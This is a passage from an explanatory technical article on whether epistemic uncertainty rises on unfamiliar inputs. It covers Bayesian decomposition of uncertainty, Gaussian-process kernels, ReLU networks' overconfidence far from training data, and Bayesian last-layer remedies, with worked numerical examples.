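# Epistemic uncertainty as a signal of unfamiliar inputs

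## What is epistemic uncertainty, and why should it rise on unfamiliar inputs?

Epistemic uncertainty is a model's uncertainty about which of the hypotheses compatible with its training data is right. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain even if the right hypothesis were known, such as uncertainty from noisy labels. Researchers widely expect epistemic uncertainty to rise sharply when an input looks unlike the training data, and so to serve as a warning. Such a warning would be useful because an ordinary classifier spreads its probability over a fixed list of classes and assigns a label even to an input that belongs to none of them.

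In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained six versions of a neural network to sort the spectra of events in the night sky into seven classes. They then tested the networks on 289 spectra from eleven rarer classes that they had left out of training. One spectrum came from a long gamma-ray burst. On average, the networks gave a 52% probability to a star torn apart by a black hole and 27% to an unusually bright supernova, and their probabilities for the leading class varied by about 18 percentage points. This disagreement correctly signalled an unfamiliar input. Another spectrum came from a blazar, a galaxy whose central black hole fires a jet towards Earth. All six networks labelled it a cataclysmic variable, a pair of stars in which one pulls gas off the other, with an average probability of 92.7% and a spread of only 4.9 points. Ten of the eleven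 blazar spectra in the set were mislabelled in this way. The training classes included active galaxies, the family to which blazars belong, so a nearly right answer was available. But a blazar's spectrum can be a smooth blue slope without distinctive lines, and at low resolution it overlaps with that of a cataclysmic variable.

Both objects were of a kind absent from training. Disagreement among the networks gave away only one of them.

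### Splitting the uncertainty of a prediction

A handwritten number with a smudge over its first digit might be 41 or 11. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty. If each reading has probability one half, a million more smudged numbers will not show which number this is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of experience, and in the standard account the right additional data reduce it, though later work disputes how reliably.

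Researchers usually quantify the two kinds of uncertainty with Bayesian inference. A hypothesis is one setting of the model's parameters. Inference starts with a broad probability distribution over hypotheses, called the prior, and reweights each hypothesis by how well it fits the training data. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. For a given input, each hypothesis gives its own class probabilities, and the model's prediction is their average, weighted by the posterior.

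Entropy measures how spread out a set of class probabilities is. It is the sum of −p ln p over the classes: zero if one class has all the probability, and ln C if C classes are equally likely. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) The entropy of the averaged prediction is the predictive uncertainty, the total, and it splits exactly in two:

*entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information*

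The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the uncertainty that remains within each hypothesis. The mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters represents epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), which traces the idea to work by MacKay, Houlsby and Depeweg between 1992 and 2018, describes the mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the parameters. If every hypothesis gives the same prediction, knowing which one is right reveals nothing about the label, so the mutual information is zero.

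Two equally weighted hypotheses and two classes are enough to see how this behaves. All entropies are in nats.

| Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Predictive (total) | Aleatoric (average entropy) | Epistemic (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
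| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the top row, the two hypotheses are nearly certain of opposite outcomes. Their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with entropy ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Each prediction alone has entropy 0.056, so the mutual information is about 0.64 nats, close to the maximum possible with two classes. Two predictions of (0.5, 0.5) give the same total entropy, but none of it is epistemic because both hypotheses describe a fair coin. Total entropy therefore does not distinguish an unfamiliar input from an ambiguous one.

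Wimmer and colleagues found that mutual information can understate epistemic uncertainty when hypotheses differ but each gives a diffuse prediction, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026). In the row with 0.7 and 0.3, for example, A and B favour opposite classes, but the score is only 0.08.

The bottom row matters most for safety. Two confident predictions that coincide give a mutual information of zero, whether the input is a typical training example or unlike anything in the training data. The formula uses only the predictions and doesn't measure how far the input lies from the training data, so novelty can raise the score only by making the hypotheses disagree. The blazar comes close to this row, and a monitor that raises an alarm on high mutual information would not flag it.

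Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of models and the input features. For example, if the model is given a clean scan of the smudged number, the "irreducible" doubt between 41 and 11 disappears.

### Why disagreement should grow away from the data

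Suppose the training data form two clouds of points, one for each class, and the hypotheses are straight lines that separate them. Many lines put every training point on the correct side, and training discards the rest. The remaining lines run at different angles because no data constrain them between and around the clouds, so a new point there falls on one side of some lines and on the other side of others. Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate epistemic uncertainty in much this way, with several classifiers that fit the observed data but give different predictions elsewhere. More points from the same two clouds would do little to reduce the uncertainty in the empty regions, which would require data from those regions.

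Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *What my deep model doesn't know*, give the example of a model trained to recognise dog breeds that is then given a cat to classify. Hypotheses that agree about the dogs in the training data can still disagree about the cat. This reasoning is still standard. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a paper on a software package for uncertainty methods, treat an input from a distribution the model has never seen as the prototypical case of ignorance, on which epistemic uncertainty should be systematically higher.

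However, hypotheses that are free to differ on an unfamiliar input may still give the same prediction. Suppose one cloud is on the left and the other on the right, so that the separating lines all run roughly up and down. A point far to the right is unfamiliar, but it lies on the right-hand side of every line, so every hypothesis gives it the same label. Whether disagreement grows with distance depends on which hypotheses the model allows and how they extend beyond the data, and the training data determine neither. Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge that new classes naturally bring high epistemic uncertainty, "but not always", because the outcome depends heavily on the assumptions built into the model. They also observe that whether an input is out of distribution does not depend on any model, which is one reason to doubt that uncertainty and novelty are the same thing.

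Researchers now also use the expectation that epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs to judge methods. Hofman and colleagues note that detecting such inputs is the most common proxy for the quality of an epistemic uncertainty estimate, so a method whose uncertainty doesn't rise on them counts as a bad estimator. That may well be correct, but a benchmark built on the expectation cannot also be independent evidence for that expectation.

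### Getting several hypotheses out of a neural network

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a neural network of useful size, so practitioners use a handful of hypotheses and estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much their predictions differ. Two methods for doing this are common in the literature.

A deep ensemble is several networks, commonly five, trained separately on the same data from different random starts. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and how much the outputs differ is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but they require training and running every network.

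Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. If it is left on afterwards, the network gives a different answer on each pass of the same input, and the spread of these answers serves as the measure of disagreement. All the passes stay close to a single solution. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, this is why the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

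### The statement that made the idea popular

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, made an influential case that epistemic uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar inputs. They began with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted-driving car's perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and suggested that a system able to assign high uncertainty to such errors might have avoided the disaster. They claimed that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty because it can identify examples unlike the training data, which aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot do.

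Kendall and Gal also tested two networks. One estimated the distance to each pixel in outdoor photographs (a dataset called Make3D), and the other labelled each pixel of street scenes as road, pavement and so on (CamVid). Both used Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes. For a numerical output such as depth, variance replaces entropy. Each pass predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the predicted variances is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted means is the epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal then gave both networks photographs of building interiors from a dataset called NYUv2.

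In the depth task, epistemic variance rose from 2.78 on familiar test images to 4.87 on the indoor ones, while aleatoric variance fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461. In the labelling task, the epistemic measure rose nearly ninefold, from 0.00136 to 0.0118. Epistemic uncertainty therefore rose in both tasks, as predicted, but the relative increase was much larger in the labelling task.

Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for data unlike the training set, yet in their own labelling task it more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. In the depth task, a network trained on a quarter of Make3D had an epistemic variance of 7.73 on familiar test images, well above the 4.87 that the network trained on the whole dataset had on unfamiliar ones. A raw value of epistemic uncertainty is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the same model's values on familiar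 data. These figures are also averages over every pixel of a whole test set, so we cannot tell from them how many individual images an alarm would have caught. The test was also an easy one, because indoor rooms look very different from outdoor scenes.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input, and how to score a detector

An input is out of distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. The distributions can differ in two separate ways.

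Covariate shift changes the inputs but not their correct labels. Examples include blur, a new camera, and nightfall for a car trained mostly on daytime video. Semantic shift introduces classes that the model was never trained on. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), for instance, treats 26 common conditions such as acne, psoriasis and melanoma as familiar, and uses impetigo, cellulitis and dozens of rarer conditions as the unseen classes. A model that still recognises a blurred stop sign has little reason to report high uncertainty, but a model shown an unseen disease should report it, because every answer available to it is wrong.

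Researchers also distinguish near OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from far OOD inputs, which clearly do not. For models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Hofman and colleagues follow a common convention and treat the image sets SSB-hard and NINCO as near, and iNaturalist (nature photographs) and Textures as far.

AUROC and FPR@95 are the usual measures of how well an uncertainty score separates OOD from in-distribution inputs. AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as in-distribution when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. For example, suppose twenty in-distribution inputs have scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD inputs have scores 5.5, 15.5, 25, 30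 and 40. The OOD input has the higher score in 5 + 15 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 80 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. To accept 95% of the in-distribution inputs, the threshold must accept scores up to 19. It then also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, so the FPR@95 is 40%.

FPR@95 is closer than AUROC to what a safety monitor delivers, because a monitor has to run at a particular threshold. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (Alom, Tran and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two measures can differ. The researchers' networks classify tumours from chemical marks on DNA, and they warn that a tumour type missing from the training data can occasionally receive a high-confidence label. With sarcomas as the familiar class and brain tumours as the unfamiliar one, their best detector reached an AUROC of 0.975 and an FPR@95 of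 0.069. A simpler detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.905 but an FPR@95 of 0.381. Both detectors use the network's internal features rather than disagreement between hypotheses, but the two measures are calculated the same way for any score.

On these measures, epistemic uncertainty sometimes separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly. In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, the average mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout reached an AUROC of 1, with no overlap between familiar and OOD scans. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* reports a more mixed result for a model whose familiar inputs were scans of organs. The epistemic score reached an AUROC of 0.978 against photographs of skin but only 0.733 against microscope images of tissue. Most people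 would call both sets far OOD, but the tissue images partly resembled the organ scans once they were shrunk to 28 by 28 grey pixels. The model's plain confidence detected the tissue images better than the epistemic score did.

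## When does exact Bayesian inference make uncertainty grow away from the data?

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout only approximate a network's posterior, so when they fail to flag an unfamiliar input, the problem may be the approximation rather than the idea of using epistemic uncertainty to detect such inputs. Gaussian processes are simple enough for exact Bayesian inference, so we can see how the posterior behaves far from the data without approximation error.

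### Gaussian-process regression

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, usually with mean zero. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the values at x and x′, so choosing a kernel sets the prior and determines how much we can learn about the function at one input from an observation at another.

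In the chapter *Regression* of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) describe inference as drawing many functions from the prior and discarding those that disagree with the observations. The remaining functions are draws from the posterior. Nobody does this in practice, because conditioning the Gaussian distribution gives the same answer with a little linear algebra.

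Suppose there are n training inputs, and each label is the function's value plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Write y for the labels, K for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, c(x) for the n kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs, and I for the identity matrix. The posterior for f(x) is then Gaussian, with

*mean = c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y*

*variance = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c(x)*

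This variance is the epistemic uncertainty. Its first term is the prior variance at x, and the second is the amount that the observations remove. (The mutual information between the label and the function is ½ ln(1 + variance/σ²). With constant noise, the two measures therefore rank inputs in the same order.)

As Rasmussen and Williams point out, the variance depends only on where the observations are, not on their labels y. Even labels that contradict the model leave its uncertainty unchanged, unless someone changes the kernel's settings in response.

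### One observation, two kernels

The squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1 is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). It is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. With a single noise-free observation at x = 0, K is the number 1, c(x) is exp(−x²/2), and the variance is 1 − exp(−x²). The variance is 0 at the observation, 0.22 at x = 0.5, 0.63 at x = 1 and 0.98 at x = 2, and further out it levels off at the prior variance of 1. A shorter length scale would make the variance rise faster. People expect epistemic uncertainty to grow away from the data in this way.

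The linear kernel, k(x, x′) = xx′, describes straight lines through the origin, f(x) = wx, where the slope w has a standard Gaussian prior. (The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Gaussian Processes and Kernels* derive the general version, with an intercept, from Bayesian linear regression.) The slope is the only unknown, so one noise-free observation at x = 1 fixes the whole line. In this case K is 1 and c(x) is x, so the variance is x² − x² = 0 at every x, even at x = 1,000,000.

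Label noise of variance 0.1 brings some uncertainty back. The variance becomes x² − x²/1.1, or x²/11:

| x | Distance from the observation at x = 1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.1 |

The model's uncertainty is the same at the observation as it is two units to the left, and it is lowest at the origin, where there is no data. It grows with distance from the origin, wherever the data are. Rasmussen and Williams remark that one would expect this growth from a linear model.

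A line forced through the origin is a contrived model, but adding an intercept only delays the problem by one observation. If the intercept also has a standard Gaussian prior, one exact observation at x = 1 leaves a variance of (x − 1)²/2, which grows away from the data. A second exact observation at any other input reduces the variance to zero everywhere.

Both models applied the same rule of inference exactly and differed only in their prior over functions, so the rise in uncertainty must come from the prior. Under the squared-exponential prior, the function's values at distant inputs are nearly independent, so an observation at 0 gives almost no information about x = 3. Under the linear prior, the values at all inputs depend on a single slope. If the true function is a line through the origin, the linear model's prediction at x = 1,000,000 is correct and its certainty is justified, however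 unfamiliar the input.

### Two hypotheses that differ everywhere

In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) give a thought experiment in which a model allows only two hypotheses, g and h, that give different values at every input. The data come from g and all lie within a bounded region. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on g, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes both inside and outside the region, even though g and h still disagree outside it.

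It takes very little data to rule out h. If g and h are one unit apart everywhere and the label noise has variance 0.1, each observation multiplies the odds in favour of g by about e⁵, or 148, on a typical draw. Three observations give odds of roughly three million to one. With h effectively ruled out, its disagreement with g no longer produces the uncertainty that should flag an unfamiliar input.

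Models used in practice have more than two hypotheses. Neural networks can approximate almost any function, so many networks should fit the training data and still differ elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning accept this but doubt that flexibility is enough to make uncertainty grow away from the data. The posterior also depends on how much weight the prior puts on each function, and a network's prior over functions comes indirectly from its architecture and the prior on its weights.

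### The kernels of infinitely wide networks

For very wide networks this prior can be written down. In 1996 Radford Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights turns into a Gaussian process as the layer becomes infinitely wide, given suitable scaling of the weights. The output is a sum of many independent contributions, one from each hidden unit, and by the central limit theorem such a sum tends to a Gaussian. Later researchers extended the result to deeper networks. The kernel is

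*k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² × average of h(u(x)) h(u(x′))*

where σ_b² and σ_w² are the prior variances of the biases and the (rescaled) weights, u(x) is the input to a hidden unit, h is the unit's activation function, and the average runs over random weights. The activation function therefore decides which kernel the network has.

The most common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. For a single numerical input, one hidden layer and both variances equal to 1, the formula that D'Angelo and Henning use simplifies to

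*k(x, x′) = 1 + [ |x − x′| + (π − θ)(1 + xx′) ] / 2π*

where θ is the absolute difference between arctan x and arctan x′. It differs from the squared-exponential kernel in two ways that matter here. The prior variance is not constant: it is 1.5 + x²/2, so it grows with distance from the origin before any data arrive. And the covariance depends on angles and sizes as well as on how far apart the inputs are.

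Two noise-free observations, at x = 9 and x = 11, show what follows from this.

| x | Distance to nearest observation | Squared-exponential variance | ReLU prior variance | ReLU posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.35 | 51.5 | 0.00001 |
| 20 | 9 | 1.00 | 201.5 | 0.0085 |
| 100 | 89 | 1.00 | 5001.5 | 1.4 |

The inputs 0 and 20 are equally far from the data, yet the ReLU model's variance is about forty times higher at 0. This is because each ReLU unit contributes a line with one bend, and under this prior half of the bends fall between −1 and 1, so the functions are nearly straight far from the origin. Two observations determine a straight line, so the model's predictions at x = 20 have low variance, for much the same reason as the linear model's did. The variance eventually grows, but it isn't clearly higher than in the gap in the data around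 the origin until x reaches about 100.

In the corresponding two-dimensional experiment, D'Angelo and Henning drew 20 training points from two round clouds, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and mapped the posterior standard deviation over the plane. With a squared-exponential kernel, it was low on the clouds and high elsewhere. With the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, it did not show this pattern, even though the model predicted the labels well. They repeated the test with 50 points on two concentric rings. The ReLU model's uncertainty was not high in the empty centre or in the empty space between the rings.

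Not all networks behave this way. With a cosine activation function, the kernel consists of a constant, a squared-exponential term and a third term that quickly vanishes unless both inputs are close to the origin. In the two-cloud experiment, this kernel's uncertainty looked just like the squared-exponential kernel's.

Radial-basis networks, whose hidden units respond only to inputs near a particular centre, also come close, and they handled the rings correctly. But their centres cluster around the origin, so the prior variance shrinks far from the origin, and the uncertainty shrinks with it. An alarm based on this uncertainty would miss the most unfamiliar inputs. Spreading the centres more widely moves the problem further out.

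### Do real networks behave like infinite ones?

Real networks have finite width. To study them, D'Angelo and Henning ran five chains of 5,000 steps each with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws samples from the posterior by simulating a particle moving through weight space. With enough steps, the samples come close to the true posterior, at least for a small network. At moderate widths, the uncertainty maps already resembled those of the matching infinite networks for the ReLU, cosine and radial-basis versions.

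They also compared two priors on the weights of the same network, one with its variance scaled to the layer width and one without. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was vastly different, so a good fit does not guarantee sensible uncertainty elsewhere.

The comparison between finite and infinite networks is visual, on problems with one or two input dimensions, and the mathematics covers only regression. For classification, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave the same pattern on the two clouds, with sampled ReLU networks agreeing even in parts of the plane without training points. The earlier *Equivalent Error Bars For Neural Network Classifiers Trained By Bayesian Inference* reports that averaging over the posterior fails to moderate class probabilities in outlying regions, and proposes a different measure for detecting outliers.

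On images, the squared-exponential kernel had no real advantage over a ReLU kernel at detecting OOD inputs, even though it has better theoretical support. D'Angelo and Henning trained exact Gaussian processes to tell two handwritten digits apart, using 1,000 images and treating the two labels as the numbers −1 and 1. They used the other eight digits and pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Against the other digits, a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 5 reached an AUROC of 0.892 and a one-layer ReLU kernel reached 0.884. Against clothing, the ReLU kernel performed excellently, with an AUROC of 0.995, slightly ahead of the squared-exponential kernel's 0.979.

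They explain this by noting that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to what images show. Some OOD images were closer to the training set than some ordinary test digits were, so no single length scale could give those digits low uncertainty and those OOD images high uncertainty. The ReLU kernel's high scores have no similar explanation, and they came with odd exceptions. The least uncertain clothing image had much lower uncertainty than the most uncertain familiar digit. When the researchers searched flat slices of image space for the points of lowest uncertainty, they found images that barely looked like digits.

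Given this result, the paper is better read as undermining the assumption that Bayesian networks are good detectors than as proving that ReLU networks are bad ones. In an earlier workshop version, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) add that Bayesian networks are often only marginally better at the task than networks with no epistemic uncertainty. They suspect that approximate inference, which causes failures of its own, does not fully explain this.

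### Is epistemic uncertainty inversely proportional to data density?

If epistemic uncertainty were inversely proportional to the density of the training inputs, it would be high wherever data are absent, and most of these worries would be unnecessary. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, including Bishop, set out to derive this relation in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (1995). They trace the conjecture to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which studied how the novelty of an input affects the reliability of a network's output, with an application to oil flow in pipelines.

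The derivation is easiest for a model that divides the input space into bins and estimates a separate constant in each. If a bin contains m observations and the prior is too weak to matter, the variance of its constant is σ²/m, as for any average of m noisy measurements. The expected number of observations in a bin is the total number N times the density p(x) times the bin's volume V. Hence

*variance ≈ σ² / (N p(x) V)*

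Williams and colleagues then showed that roughly the same formula holds for smoother models if V is replaced by the size of the neighbourhood whose labels contribute to the prediction at x. They had to assume that the model is a weighted sum of fixed functions, that the data overwhelm the prior, and that the neighbourhood is small compared with the distances over which the density changes.

They checked the formula on 1,000 points drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians. The inverse of the variance followed the density closely for three kinds of model with 16 basis functions, and also for a tiny neural network trained on 200 points. Where data were sparse, the neighbourhoods became wide and irregular, and the approximation could no longer be expected to hold.

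The authors acknowledged that the relation holds, at best, in regions of high data density, where label noise is much larger than the epistemic term anyway. The formula is therefore reliable only where inputs are familiar and no novelty signal is needed. Qazaz (1996) likewise derived only an approximate relation, in the limit of infinite data, in the doctoral thesis *Bayesian error bars for regression*.

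In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) cite Qazaz and Bishop for the claim that uncertainty is approximately inversely proportional to data density in linear models and multi-layer networks. They omit the condition that the density must be high and base an OOD detector on the relation, a use that the derivation does not support.

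The examples above show how the formula fails. For the squared-exponential kernel, the proportionality does not hold, but the variance still orders inputs sensibly. With one observation at 0, there are no data at x = 2 or x = 200, so the formula would make the variance infinite at both. The actual variances are 0.98 and 1.00, because the variance cannot exceed its prior value.

A straight-line model can even be more certain in a gap between observations than at the observations themselves. Suppose the slope and intercept have standard Gaussian priors, and there are 50 observations at x = −3 and 50 at x = 3, with noise of variance 0.1. The posterior variance is about 0.0020 at the two clusters but only 0.0010 at x = 0, in the middle of the gap. The data overwhelm the prior here, and the model is a weighted sum of fixed functions, but the assumption about neighbourhoods fails because every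 observation helps to determine the whole line. The ReLU example fails in a similar way, since the variances at x = 0 and x = 20 differ by a factor of forty although the density is zero at both.

A weaker claim holds for the squared-exponential kernel, namely that the variance returns to its prior value far from the data. D'Angelo and Henning describe this variance as, loosely speaking, a constant minus the data density. The constant is the prior variance, and the subtracted term is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training input. Every bump fades with distance, so the subtracted term shrinks to zero far from the data. The sum resembles a density estimate less closely than they suggest. They state that the weights are never negative, but with exact observations at 0 and 1, the bump at 0 has a weight of −0.37 when the model predicts at x = 2.

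Williams and colleagues also proved results that do not assume a high data density. For models that are weighted sums of fixed functions, additional data never increase the epistemic variance at any input. A single observation reduces this variance below the noise variance at the observed input, and the width of the reduction depends on the prior covariance. An input that has zero prior covariance with every training input keeps its full prior variance. Williams and colleagues advised choosing the prior on the weights to produce a desired covariance between function values, because a convenient default prior implies a different covariance for each choice of basis functions. D'Angelo and Henning made a similar argument a quarter of a century later.

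The intuition behind the conjecture can also hold in practice. Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, trained a network to estimate the brightness of a simulated flash in small, noisy images. Half of the 10,000 training images contained no flash, and the network had low epistemic uncertainty on these plentiful, similar-looking images. However, the inference was approximate, and the comparison was between common and rare kinds of training image, so it gives little evidence about regions with no data.

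*Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) goes further and ties epistemic uncertainty to input density from the outset, so uncertainty rises as density falls. One estimate it lists is the distance from an input to the nearest class average, scaled by the spread of the data. This score grows away from the data by construction, and it would have flagged x = 1,000,000 in the linear example, even though every hypothesis left in the posterior gives the same answer there.

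## Why can a neural network be confident about an input unlike any it was trained on?

An ordinary classifier keeps a single setting of its weights, so it has no posterior over them and no epistemic variance that could rise on unfamiliar inputs. People often use its confidence, the largest of its class probabilities, as a makeshift substitute, treating low confidence as a warning. But in one very common kind of network, confidence approaches certainty when the input is far enough from the training data.

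### Along almost any ray, confidence tends to 1

A ReLU unit is linear on each side of its bend, so a network of these units is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every output, called a logit, is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap g between the larger logit and the smaller one, and equals 1/(1 + e^−g).

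Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, multiply an input x by a growing factor t, so that the points tx trace a ray from the origin. The ray passes through regions on each of which the network is linear. These regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it, and since there are finitely many, the ray must eventually stay in one. From then on, every logit changes linearly with t. One logit has the largest slope, so its lead over the others grows without limit and the softmax probability of its class tends to 1.

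If the gap is 0.5t, the confidence is 0.73 at t = 2 and 0.99995 at t = 20, and no step of the calculation uses the location of the training data. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant, so the network still becomes overconfident, but at a larger t. With a constant of 10, it reaches 0.99995 at t = 200.

The proof assumes that no two logits have the same linear part in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition, and it is hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it everywhere. The result holds for "almost any" ray because it excludes the rare directions in which two logits tie for the steepest slope.

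In radial-basis networks, by contrast, all the logits shrink to zero far from the training data, so the prediction approaches equal probabilities for all classes.

Many recent networks use smooth activation functions such as the GELU instead of the ReLU. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that the theorem doesn't automatically extend to these networks. The GELU network they measured diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and flattens to zero on the other. A network usually contains units facing each way, so divergence on both sides isn't very surprising.

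### Do several networks help?

One can also train several networks and measure their disagreement. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to this case. It shows that as one feature of the input grows without limit and the others stay fixed, four measures converge to fixed values: the highest class probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the predictive entropy and the mutual information. The proof requires that, for each network, every logit depends on every feature in the region where the input ends up.

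The fixed value can be high or low. Far from the training data, each network typically puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the mutual information depends only on how many networks favor each class. If five networks agree, it tends to 0, and if they split three to two, it tends to 0.67 nats, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. The theorem rules out a score that keeps rising with distance, but it doesn't determine whether an ensemble's score levels off high enough to flag the input as unfamiliar.

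Ulmer and Cinà make a broader claim in their subtitle, that uncertainty estimation with ReLU classifiers "fails at reliable OOD detection". Their evidence is mostly a set of maps for a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. Large open-ended regions of constant uncertainty appeared for a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble, but were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that diverse networks could in theory succeed, and leave the link between diversity and the final level of uncertainty to later work. Rocha and colleagues found the kind of failure that Ulmer and Cinà had in mind. On a synthetic function, deep ensembles were confident and wrong at distant inputs.

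### A Bayesian last layer

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proposed a partial remedy that takes little computation. They keep the trained network but replace the weights of its last layer with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained values. This Gaussian usually comes from a Laplace approximation, which sets its width from the curvature of the posterior at its peak. The network doesn't need retraining, and for two classes the predicted labels stay the same.

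The gap between the logits now has a mean m and a variance v. Averaging the confidence over this distribution has no exact formula, but the usual probit approximation is

*confidence ≈ 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = m / √(1 + πv/8)*

Along a ray, the features that feed the last layer eventually grow in proportion to t. The mean of the gap then grows like t and its variance like t². If the mean is 0.5t and the variance is 0.25t², the 1 under the square root becomes negligible for large t, the factors of t cancel, and z approaches 1.60. The confidence therefore levels off at about 0.83. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the variance grew like t³ instead.

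| t | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer, variance 0.25t² | Variance 0.25t³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Far from the training data, nearly every setting of the last layer gives one class or the other a probability close to 1, so the limit of the average confidence is the share of settings that favour the leading class. Here that share is 84%, and the probit approximation comes close to it.

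Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, with two classes, confidence far from the training data has a bound below 1. This keeps confidence from approaching 1 in the limit, but it doesn't make confidence a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. The bound can be very close to 1: with a variance of 0.01t² in the example, the confidence levels off at 0.9997. Even at 0.83, the distant input looks more familiar than an ordinary test image near the boundary between two classes, which might get 0.6. The last layer also receives only the features computed by the earlier layers, so an unfamiliar input with the same features as a familiar one gets the same variance.

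The result also depends on the prior variance of the weights. A larger variance lowers confidence far from the training data, but also on familiar inputs. The researchers chose the variance using both familiar images and uniform noise, then tested the method on uniform noise multiplied by 100. With two classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, average confidence fell from 98.9% to 50.6% on this noise and from 96.3% to 76.4% on familiar test images.

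The proof does not cover more than two classes, and there the method failed badly in one of four cases. A network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST still had an average confidence of 99.9% on noise multiplied by 2,000, and its AUROC was 0.096, far worse than guessing. Using a Gaussian over all the layers lowered the confidence to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 0.973.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) traced the remaining overconfidence to the quadratic growth of the variance. The paper added a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many ReLU features. Its variance grows cubically, whereas the prior variance of the ReLU kernel in the previous section grows only quadratically. The standard deviation therefore grows faster than the mean, and the confidence falls towards an even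 split between the classes, as in the last column of the table.

### Changing what grows

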